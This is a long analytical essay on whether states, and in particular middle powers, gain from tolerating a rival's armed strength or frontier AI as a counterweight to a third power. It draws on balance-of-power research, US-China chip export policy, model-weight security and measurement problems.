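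Destroying a rival looks riskier in light of these findings, because the victor cannot assume that anyone else will take the rival's place. Relying on the rival also looks riskier, because it may hold back from opposing the third power for the same reasons as the states that Qin conquered.

Europe has a better record of balancing, at least on land. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. They found no such pattern against leading sea powers. Their study of five centuries of coalitions, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), found that the more naval and global power one state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. States also allied with the leading sea power more often than against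 it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

Whether a rival will oppose the third power may therefore depend on what kind of power the third power is. The evidence that it will is strongest when the third power is a land power close to dominating its region, as Britain feared Russia might become in 1814. A victor that is the leading sea power can also expect to attract other allies, so it may not need the rival. However, counting alliances misses states that act as counterweights without being anyone's ally, as Carthage did in Hiero's time.

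### Whether the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend

Researchers can test this old saying with structural balance theory, which comes from social psychology. They mark each relation between two states as friendly (+1) or hostile (−1), then multiply the three signs in every group of three states. The group is balanced if the product is positive, which happens when all three are friends or when two friends share an enemy. The theory predicts that unbalanced groups will become balanced.

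If a victor, its spared rival and a third power are all hostile to one another, the product of the three signs is −1 and the group is unbalanced. Changing any one sign would balance it. The victor and the rival might become friends, but the rival might also befriend the third power, as Germany did in August 1939. The theory doesn't predict which will happen. A victor that wants only a counterweight also doesn't need the rival's friendship and would be happy for the other two to stay enemies.

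*What is the enemy of my enemy?* (Maoz, Terris and colleagues, 2007) is the most direct test, and its results are discouraging. It examined relations between states from 1816 to 2001 and found that states with the same enemies and allies were disproportionately likely to be each other's allies and enemies at the same time. These mixed relationships were more common between neighbours, states of similar strength and existing strategic rivals, and a victor and a rival it has left strong may well be all three. They were less common between democracies, trading partners and members of the same international organisations. They also made conflict more likely.

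Partners that distrust each other can still fight well together. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) models rivals that ally against a common threat. Because the partners also fear each other, they commit more resources and leave less of the work to others, which raises their chance of winning. The result comes from a model, and it applies only once the rivals have agreed to fight together.

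Oishi and Sakuwa (2020), in *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations*, asked whether the pattern changed over time. For each year from 1816 to 2009, they drew a network of all sovereign states, with offensive and defensive alliances as friendly ties and long-term rivalries as hostile ones. They then shuffled the friendly and hostile labels among the same ties 1,000 times to see how many balanced groups would occur by chance.

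Balanced groups of states were significantly more common than expected by chance from 1816 to 1866 and from 1942 to 2009, but the difference was much less clear between 1867 and 1941. Oishi and Sakuwa link the change after 1866 to German unification, which merged many small allied states into one, and the change after 1941 to the Second World War, after which the Western alliance absorbed West Germany, Japan and Italy. Part of the postwar support for the theory therefore comes from victors turning defeated enemies into allies.

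But the measure also counts groups of three friends, which have nothing to do with shared enemies. The twelve founders of NATO formed 220 such groups by signing one treaty. Oishi and Sakuwa separately tested how groups change, which is more relevant to a spared rival, and found no firm evidence that unbalanced groups tended to break up or become balanced. Three mutually hostile states could apparently stay that way.

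Other studies disagree with Oishi and Sakuwa about when the theory holds. *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024) divides 1910 to 1945 into five-year periods and finds more balance than expected in all of them except 1936–1940, whereas Oishi and Sakuwa found little support for the theory before 1942. It counts military disputes as hostile ties, while Oishi and Sakuwa used long-term rivalries. The difference probably matters a good deal in a world war, when alliances and battles sort many states into two camps. A 2015 study by Patrick Doreian and Andrej Mrvar, summarised in *Defensive Alliances in Signed Networks* (2023), found imbalance rising between 1946 and 1999, a period in which Oishi and Sakuwa's results favour the theory.

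*Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), a review, concludes that the evidence for structural balance is better for small groups of states than for the international system as a whole. It also notes that most pairs of states have neither an alliance nor an open conflict, so the results depend on how researchers treat neutral pairs. A spared rival that stays out of the victor's dispute with the third power could easily count as neutral and so drop out of the data.

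### Whether harsh terms make peace last

A victor also needs to know whether the rival will attack again. Suzanne Werner, in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), studied how long peace lasted between former enemies after wars between 1816 and 1992. She compared three explanations for why peace collapsed: the settlement left disputes unresolved, nobody enforced it, or one side later had reason to demand better terms. The third explained the most. A shift in relative strength after the settlement gives one side such a reason, as in the commitment problem, so a rival whose strength stays fixed should be less dangerous than one that keeps growing.

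Virginia Page Fortna was more optimistic about written terms. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) she analysed cease-fires in wars between states after 1945, controlling for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes all seemed to help. A victor can use most of these without shrinking the rival's army.

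Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, extended Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and reached a different conclusion. They found that the strength of a cease-fire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted, but that it lasted longer when foreigners imposed a new regime at the end of the war. This effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. Their longer period includes both world wars, and the obvious examples of imposed regimes are those in Germany, Italy and Japan after 1945, which never fought their conquerors again. Reiter adds in E-International Relations that imposing a regime preserves peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

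Research on a wider range of interventions is much less favourable. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, used a new dataset and a study of the Congo wars, and found that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and its target more often than it improves them. Downes (2021), in *Catastrophic Success*, examined two centuries of cases and found that imposed regime change raises the risk of civil war and the violent removal of leaders, without reducing the risk of conflict between the intervener and its target.

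Good Authority's *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* explains why imposed rulers can disappoint. Dictators with little support at home depend on their foreign patron, but the patron may try to remove them too if they turn against it. Outsiders who try to create democracies usually fail.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Lo and colleagues studied the aftermath of wars between states, in which the victor had often destroyed the loser's army. Downes also counted governments overthrown without such a war, so the target might still have had an army and a hostile population. The sample's starting date also matters. Hashimoto notes in H-Diplo/ISSF that European monarchists and republicans imposed regimes on one another between 1770 and 1850, and a sample that begins in 1914 omits all of these cases, including the Bourbon restoration.

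A victor that wants a counterweight needs its former rival both to stay at peace with it and to hold back a third power. Reiter could count Iraq as a success because its new government was not going to attack other countries, but Iraq had also stopped holding back Iran. A study of how long peace lasts between two former enemies cannot measure that loss.

### How long enforced disarmament lasts

Victors rarely leave a beaten enemy's forces alone. Philip Towle, in *Enforced Disarmament* (1997), observes that democracies have imposed some disarmament after every major victory since 1815. His history compares cases from Napoleon's limits on Prussia to the inspections in Iraq. It describes details of enforcement that statistical studies leave out, but gives no success rate because the cases are too few and too different.

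The dates of three sets of limits still suggest a pattern.

| Limits | In force | What had changed when they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia: army of 42,000 men | 1808–1813 | Napoleon had lost his army in Russia |
| Russia: no navy on the Black Sea | 1856–1870 | France, one of the enforcers, was losing a war to Prussia |
| Germany: the Versailles limits | 1920–1935 | The inspectors and occupying troops had left |

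None of the three lasted much more than fifteen years, and each ended when the enforcers had become weaker or had lost interest. The first two are especially troubling for a victor that fears a third power. Prussia broke free by joining Russia against Napoleon, and Russia recovered its rights because its former enemies were busy with another war. A third power's challenge can therefore free the rival from its limits just when the victor most needs to know which side the rival will take.

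A victor can also come to regret a successful disarmament, as the United States did in Japan. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 military occupations after wars between 1815 and 2003, examines how the Americans used their power to make reluctant Japanese politicians comply with burdensome terms, including rearmament.

### The study that is missing

None of this research isolates the decision to leave a rival armed because of a third power. Alliance studies do not record whether one state could have disarmed another, and studies of peace terms do not record which state the victor feared next. Testing the argument would require a dataset with one entry for each occasion when a state had a real chance to weaken a rival and feared a third power. Each entry would record how strong all three states were, what the first one decided, and why.

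The comparison group would be states that also feared a third power but disarmed their rivals. For both groups, researchers would check after ten and twenty-five years whether the third power had attacked or coerced the state, whether the rival had opposed the third power, and whether the rival had turned against the state. The people coding the states' motives should not know how each case ended, because they might otherwise read foresight into decisions that worked.

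Motives would be the hardest to code. Governments often give several reasons at once, as the Bush administration did in 1991, and many kept no records or have since lost them. If researchers included only well-documented cases, they would mostly be studying Britain and the United States since about 1800. Both were usually leading sea powers, and according to Levy and Thompson, other states treat such powers differently.

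It is also hard to tell which states had a choice. Most states leave their rivals armed because they cannot disarm them. Including those states in the dataset would make sparing a rival look extremely common, without showing whether victors had chosen well. West Germany's rearmament would clearly belong in the data. The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 is a more doubtful case, since officials were not sure an attack would work.

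Even careful coding would leave few cases. If a third of the 137 occupations involved a feared third power, and the occupiers spared the rival in half of those, each group would have about 23 cases. If sparing a rival doubled the risk of a later war from 20% to 40%, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about two times in three. Detecting it reliably would take around 80 cases in each group. Adding peacetime decisions would help, but it is hardest to show that the state could have acted in those cases.

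The two groups would also differ in ways that affect the result. Victors are probably more willing to spare rivals that already seem harmless, which would make sparing look safer than it is. Deterrence is also hard to identify, because a third power that was deterred by the spared rival and one that never intended to attack both stay at peace. The third power's archives might show which was the case, but they often stay closed for decades.

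## The case for tolerating a rival's frontier AI

Qin took many years to conquer the states around it. Some AI researchers think a country could gain the same dominance much faster if it alone had superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. If they are right, a second country with comparable AI would protect all the others, even if it were hostile to most of them. Hiero reasoned about Carthage in much the same way. But the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, and neither has an obvious third power to balance, so it is unclear which government could use this argument.

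### Why a second holder might protect everyone else

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They describe two degrees of advantage. With the lesser, the country could subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a state's critical infrastructure. With the greater, it could also find its enemies' nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down any missiles they fired back. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other countries and keep doing so.

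States without nuclear weapons would gain the most from a second state having frontier AI, since even a smaller lead in AI could leave them defenceless. They would have this reason to want a second holder even if the leading state were friendly, because its next government might not be, a worry Castlereagh also had about Tsar Alexander I.

A leader might also prefer to share power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of having all of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the value of a share rises with its square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning everything, the gamble is worth 0.8 to it, and it should accept any guaranteed share above 64%, because √0.64 = 0.8. China,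 with a 20% chance, should accept anything above 4%. That leaves 32% for them to bargain over.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has a reason to share. A rival's own frontier AI could solve this commitment problem, because the rival would not have to rely on the winner's promise. But for the leader, tolerating a rival for this reason is insurance against losing the race, whether or not there is a third power. The insurance also becomes less attractive as the leader grows more confident. For example, if the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would want at least a 98% share.

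Some doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, which would mean that nuclear states already have some protection. It also cites others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In that case, a second country will get superintelligence whether or not anyone chooses to tolerate it.

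### Who has a third power to balance

In the earlier three-state example, the victor had to leave its rival enough strength to cover the gap between the third power's strength and the victor's. A rough version of the same calculation is possible for AI, using compute (the chips and processing capacity that train and run AI systems). *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, China had 15%, and everyone else had 10%. The table adds an imaginary middle power with 2%.

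| State choosing | Third power it fears | Gap | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (75) | Any state except China (at most 10) | None | Nobody needed |
| China (15) | United States (75) | 60 | All other states together (10) |
| Middle power (2) | United States (75) | 73 | China (15) |
| Middle power (2) | China (15) | 13 | United States (75) |

On these figures, the United States has no use for China as a counterweight. A middle power that fears the United States does have a use for China, but China is much too weak to balance the United States. Only a middle power that fears China has a strong enough counterweight, which is the United States. That middle power has no real decision to make about tolerating American AI, because the United States can build it without anyone's permission.

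The table probably understates China's value to countries that fear the United States. China's small nuclear arsenal could deter a much larger power, and a second-best AI programme might also prevent dominance without matching the leader. The gap between models seems smaller than the gap in compute. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that openly released language models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks. China's leading developers release many of their models openly.

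Russia, the first candidate for a third power that either leader might fear, has no frontier AI developer, so neither leader needs the other's AI to hold Russian AI back. Russia looks more like one of the outsiders. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. At the end of 2024 he told his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that builds one of Russia's main models, to work with China on AI.

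A bloc of middle powers is also a long way from the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of July 2026, no developer in the twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fell short. Segal warns that the middle powers may never catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of power and money and AI begins to improve itself.

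Even if such a bloc did catch up, most of its likely members would be American allies, so Washington would hardly want Chinese AI to balance them. China might see the bloc as a check on the United States, but only if it expected those allies to side against Washington. A third centre of AI development could also make joint restraint harder. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that the United States and China could now build an agreement and bring their allies into it. If more countries were developing frontier AI, the agreement would have to satisfy more governments.

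Washington might have more reason to fear its own companies. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government planned to spend about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. He thinks a company with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or make new weapons to seize power. But a Chinese model would be an odd way to restrain an American company, since Washington can use its laws and buy from the company's competitors.

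A few smaller countries have some control over who can build frontier AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that goes with them. These countries are the best placed to help China keep up with the United States in AI, but they have little reason to want Chinese AI as a counterweight, because all three depend on American protection and Taiwan fears a Chinese invasion. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one of ASML's most advanced machines to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse under American pressure and ASML never shipped the machine.

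### Primacy, a standoff or open sale

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against parity in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He expected China to be a serious competitor once its leaders understood the stakes, because it could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked.

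Aschenbrenner objects to parity mainly because of safety as well as Chinese intentions. A country two months ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped to check whether its systems were reliable, while a country with a two-year lead could spend six months doing so. He also doubts that arms control would work. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret programme would be far more tempting.

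Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to gain a clear lead and only then offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. The timing weakens this plan, because the United States would be making its promise just when, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning, it had the least need to keep it. Aschenbrenner also expects countries that are falling behind to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the lead becomes permanent, so they might not wait for the offer.

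Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American bid for monopoly because they think China would act against a project that threatened to dominate China or to lose control of its own AI. Under their alternative, the "Multipolar Strategy", the great powers would threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. They would also keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small rogue states, and compete by building up their own industries and armed forces.

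Like a traditional balance of power, the strategy aims to prevent any state from dominating, but it does not require the United States to keep China strong. The United States would tolerate ordinary Chinese AI because stopping all of it would be unnecessary and dangerous, but it would still try to stay competitive and prevent chip smuggling. The two leading states would restrain each other directly. A third country would have no part in the standoff, though it would benefit if this worked, since neither leading state could dominate it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers controls built into chips that would stop any state from getting too far ahead, which is closer to traditional balancing.

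Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a "hands-off" position, whose supporters oppose controls on AI chips because they think controls concentrate power and could lead to a single world government. They would sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they want rivals to have the means to build frontier AI, for a reason close to Hiero's.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this neither credible nor coherent as a national security strategy. They argue that AI often favours attackers. A new virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and utilities often run software for years without fixing known flaws. These are good reasons not to sell chips to a terrorist group, but they don't address the worry about concentrated power. A seller could supply a few large states to prevent a monopoly and still refuse everyone else. The better objection to selling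 to a state like China is that the seller cannot ensure the buyer will use the chips to restrain a third power, and the United States has no third power it wants to restrain.

Rendall and colleagues give Washington a different reason for restraint, one that does not depend on protecting other countries. They argue that an all-out race could end with China ahead, in war, or with AI that nobody controls, and that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, an American sprint could turn it into the competitor Aschenbrenner feared. They want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race, which would mean tolerating Chinese AI.

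### Why the United States sells China some chips

American officials have mostly justified chip controls as necessary to stay ahead. In September 2022, shortly before the first broad controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A state that wanted China as a counterweight would worry about the lead becoming too large.

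The Trump administration has allowed more sales. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier rules, but it reversed itself in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip from the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell line, and that the American government would take a quarter of the revenue. He said the sales would support American jobs and that the country would keep its lead in AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser at the time, had argued that export bans would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

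These arguments favor keeping China dependent on American chips, which works against balancing. If China needs the chips, Washington can weaken Chinese AI by withholding them, so China would be a poor counterweight to the United States. It could still help America balance another power, as it did when Washington sold it radars and fighter electronics in the 1980s. But American officials then named the Soviet Union as the power to balance, while Lutnick and Trump named no third power. Chinese regulators seem to have noticed the danger of dependence, since they discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

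Washington tightened its policy again in November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a new rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new curbs to test the US-China truce.

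In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such sales would help Chinese AI while keeping it behind. China could be less than two or three years behind in AI, since it could use more of the older chips or improve its algorithms. Still, Aschenbrenner thought a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be decisive, so Trump's suggestion is compatible with seeking primacy.

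The administration was also divided. According to Head Topics, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, and Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. Trump told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Trade and summit diplomacy explain this timing better than any theory about balancing a third power.

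### How other countries use the rivalry

Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with enough skill and freedom to deal with both the United States and China. They can delay choosing between the two, align with one on some issues only, or help to set standards that both accept. The last role exists because even developers only partly understand their systems, and neither country can easily verify the other's capabilities or promises. A trusted third country could test and certify systems for both. The European Union may also be able to connect the two. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that American and Chinese research had long been drifting apart, with other countries linking them.

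This gives middle powers a reason to prefer two leaders to one, because they can act as go-betweens only if there are two sides. But the reason is weaker than Hiero's, because the swing states could gain influence and better terms even if neither leader could ever conquer or coerce them.

Countries without a frontier AI developer have less influence over developers than over the customers who use AI. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the rules they examined in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions required the developer of a model to evaluate it. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without a frontier developer may end up on a "permanent periphery", suffering AI's disruption but getting few of its benefits.

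China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, give countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates an alternative to American products. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using models from Meta and Google. The Emirati technology group G42 removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The next year G42 and a state university released a Qwen-based reasoning model that ran on American chips.

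These choices are weak evidence of balancing, because Qwen was free, capable and easy to adapt. They may still have some of the effects of balancing. A country that already has a Chinese model on its own servers can bargain harder with an American supplier, and neither Beijing nor Alibaba can take that model back. But the country cannot make Alibaba release the next model, and it probably needs American chips to run either one.

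Sovereign AI programmes aim to avoid dependence on either leader. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and proposes measuring it separately for compute and for frontier models. A country that runs Qwen in its own data centre would score well on compute but zero on frontier models. South Korea has tried to gain more control over models by funding a competition to build a national one. In January 2026 it eliminated the entry from Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because the entry used a component from Qwen. The European Union plans to spend €20 billion on a handful of very large AI computing centres.

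Countries with these programmes resemble the victor that builds up its own forces instead of relying on its rival's. The programmes may protect them against losing access to foreign models, a more modest aim than matching the United States. Segal doubts that even AI sovereignty is realistic for most middle powers.

Southeast Asian data centres came closest to doing for China what Hiero did for Carthage. Their owners helped China get around Washington's controls by renting American chips to Chinese companies. The owners probably wanted the rent, and their governments wanted the investment. The November rule also shows how little control the owners and governments had, since Washington could restrict the supply of new chips without their consent.

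### What Washington and Beijing say about each other's AI

The United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's term for AI, when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. It is supposed to cover both risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

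Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the US-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. He expected them to keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

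Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* suggests that Beijing's more urgent aim was to stop further export controls.

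Trump, with about two years left in office, gave Xi a more personal assurance that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The simplest explanation for American tolerance of China's AI programme is that the United States has no good way to end it. Robert Johnson reached a similar conclusion about China's nuclear plants in 1964. China now has hundreds of warheads, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. They think this could change if one side's AI were clearly about to give it a decisive advantage.

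None of the American or Chinese officials quoted here defended the other country's frontier AI as a counterweight. An American official who did so would contradict what both parties have told voters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China".

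The public statements closest to this argument come from governments worried about being left behind. Putin objected to a monopoly on AI in 2017, and in July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both were arguing for their own countries' access to AI, and neither suggested preserving an enemy's. A middle power with Hiero's reasons would have to speak more carefully, because publicly welcoming China's frontier AI could endanger its supply of American chips.

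## Why an AI counterweight is hard to measure, direct and keep in place

A middle power that wants a rival to keep its frontier AI, for Hiero's reasons, still has to judge how strong that AI is, whom the rival will use it against and how long the balance will last. Governments had trouble making all three judgments about armies. AI makes each harder, mostly because it may improve much faster than armies grow and because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy the model.

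### Growth that outruns the margin

In the original example, a victor with 90 units could match a third power with 140 as long as its rival kept at least 50. That assumed no state grew stronger. If AI lets the third power double its strength while the other two grow by half, the third power has 280 units and the others have 135 and 75, or 210 together. The third power's share of the total rises from 50% to 57%, so it dominates even though both its opponents are stronger than before.

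Leaving the rival all of its original 70 units would not have prevented this, because the pair would have reached only 240. If the third power grows by a factor of *g* and the others by *h*, the rival must start with at least 140*g*/*h* − 90 units for the pair to match the third power. Here that is about 97 units, more than the rival ever had.

With 70 units, the pair can let the third power outgrow them by about 14% in total. If the third power's strength grows by 5% a year and the pair's by 3%, this margin lasts about seven years, long enough to rearm or find another ally. If the third power's strength doubles every year while the pair's grows by half, the margin lasts less than six months.

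AI could open such a gap by speeding up AI research. Suppose a country's AI does all of its AI research, so that a system twice as good does twice as much research each month. Progress will then accelerate if the next doubling in quality needs less than twice as much research as the last one, and slow down if it needs more. While progress is accelerating, the country that reaches each doubling first pulls further ahead.

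Rendall and colleagues think this feedback may already have begun, because AI agents now play a crucial role in building new AI systems. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which they cite, Ben Rank and colleagues tested part of this process by giving AI agents ten hours on a single chip to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The best agent's models scored about 23% on average, against 51% for the versions the models' developers released. The agents sometimes beat the developers at one narrow skill, and newer agents would probably do better.

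People's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a trial by the research group METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably save programmers time.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI research can accelerate for long, because ideas usually become harder to find and growth runs into bottlenecks. For example, a million AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. But in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

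This evidence is much stronger for faster research than for runaway growth. Faster research could still upset a balance if one country benefited much more than the others.

### Strength that nobody can count

The officers who inspected Germany after 1918 could count guns. The nearest equivalent for AI is measuring compute, since large data centres are hard to hide and few companies make the best chips. But compute is not enough to measure a country's AI capability, as Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, explains in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). One country may control a data centre in another, an observer outside the building cannot tell whether its chips are being used to develop medicines or weapons, and a country with better algorithms can do more with the same chips.

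Benchmarks, which score models on standard tasks, have different problems. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI imprecise and often inaccurate. They cite a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Even a reliable coding score would be weak evidence of how well a navy could use the model, because that also depends on the navy's sensors, weapons and crews. Published scores also leave out any models that developers keep private.

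The victor's rule magnifies such errors, as in the original example. If the third power's strength could be between 100 and 200 units, the rival needs to keep between 10 and 110. The victor could disarm the rival almost completely if 10 units are enough, but if 110 are needed, the rival was never strong enough to help.

Hacking adds further uncertainty, because a government may overestimate its own forces if it does not know that an enemy has already broken into the systems that control them. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. James Fearon, who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, suggests that the same uncertainty might discourage war, because no commander could be confident that a complicated attack would work. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders realise how little they know.

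### A capability without a front line

A victor can influence whom an army threatens by influencing where it is stationed. West German divisions stood between allied divisions and faced east, and Israel reportedly wanted Russian troops on the Syrian coast but not near its own border. An AI model can't be positioned this way. A system that finds flaws in the third power's networks can also find them in the victor's, and a data centre can switch between the two tasks within hours.

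It is also harder for the victor to see how much of the third power's AI effort the rival absorbs. Soviet divisions on the Chinese border gave Washington a rough idea of how much Soviet strength China was tying down. But if the third power uses its AI to spy on the rival, the victor may never find out, and it cannot tell how much of that effort would be redirected at the victor if the rival disappeared.

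AI-controlled weapons do have locations, so a victor could learn something from where the rival keeps its drones and missiles. Fearon expects AI to favour the defender on land, since attackers have to cross ground where better sensors can find them. If he is right, a rival's AI would be less useful both for invading the victor and for threatening the third power's territory, and the victor could defend itself more easily without help.

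AI also changes how to calculate the effect of divided loyalty. In the earlier formula, *d* was the fraction of the rival's strength that counted against the third power and *s* the fraction that helped it. These fractions cannot add up to more than one for soldiers, but they can for AI, because the rival can use a model against the third power while the third power runs a copy of it. If both fractions equal one, the victor and its rival have 160 units and the third power has 210, which leaves the same gap of 50 as if the rival had no forces at all. The copy helps the third power much less if the third power already has better AI.

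### What copying does to a balance

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the result is a file of numbers that a thief could carry out on a few hard drives. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 distinct ways to steal such a file. Brundage gives examples of how exposed AI companies have been. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and American prosecutors charged a Chinese national in 2024 with stealing trade secrets from Google. As of 2025, Anthropic had only recently claimed to be protected against sophisticated attackers who did not work for a government.

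Theft from the leader can help preserve a balance by bringing the followers closer, but theft from the counterweight may upset it if the thief is the third power, or may pass the capability to someone neither government wants to have it. Chinese notes on a nuclear warhead took roughly twenty years to reach Libya through A. Q. Khan's network, whereas an open-weight model can reach every country on the day its developer publishes it.

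A stolen copy of a model, however, needs chips to run on and does not include the people or equipment that will build the next model. It starts to become outdated immediately, unless it is good enough at AI research to improve itself. A government that steals one model may therefore soon have to steal another, whereas China could build more torpedoes once its engineers knew how.

This protection may weaken with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. There could then be too many holders for anyone to manage as a balance between a few states. Brundage thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping the most capable models away from terrorists and smaller states, and that each might even prefer the other's models to be secure. A government that relied on a rival's AI as a counterweight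 would have the same reason to want it well guarded.

### When a lead becomes decisive

The third power has so far gained strength gradually enough for the usual balance-of-power calculations to apply. But many people who worry about AI fear that one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.

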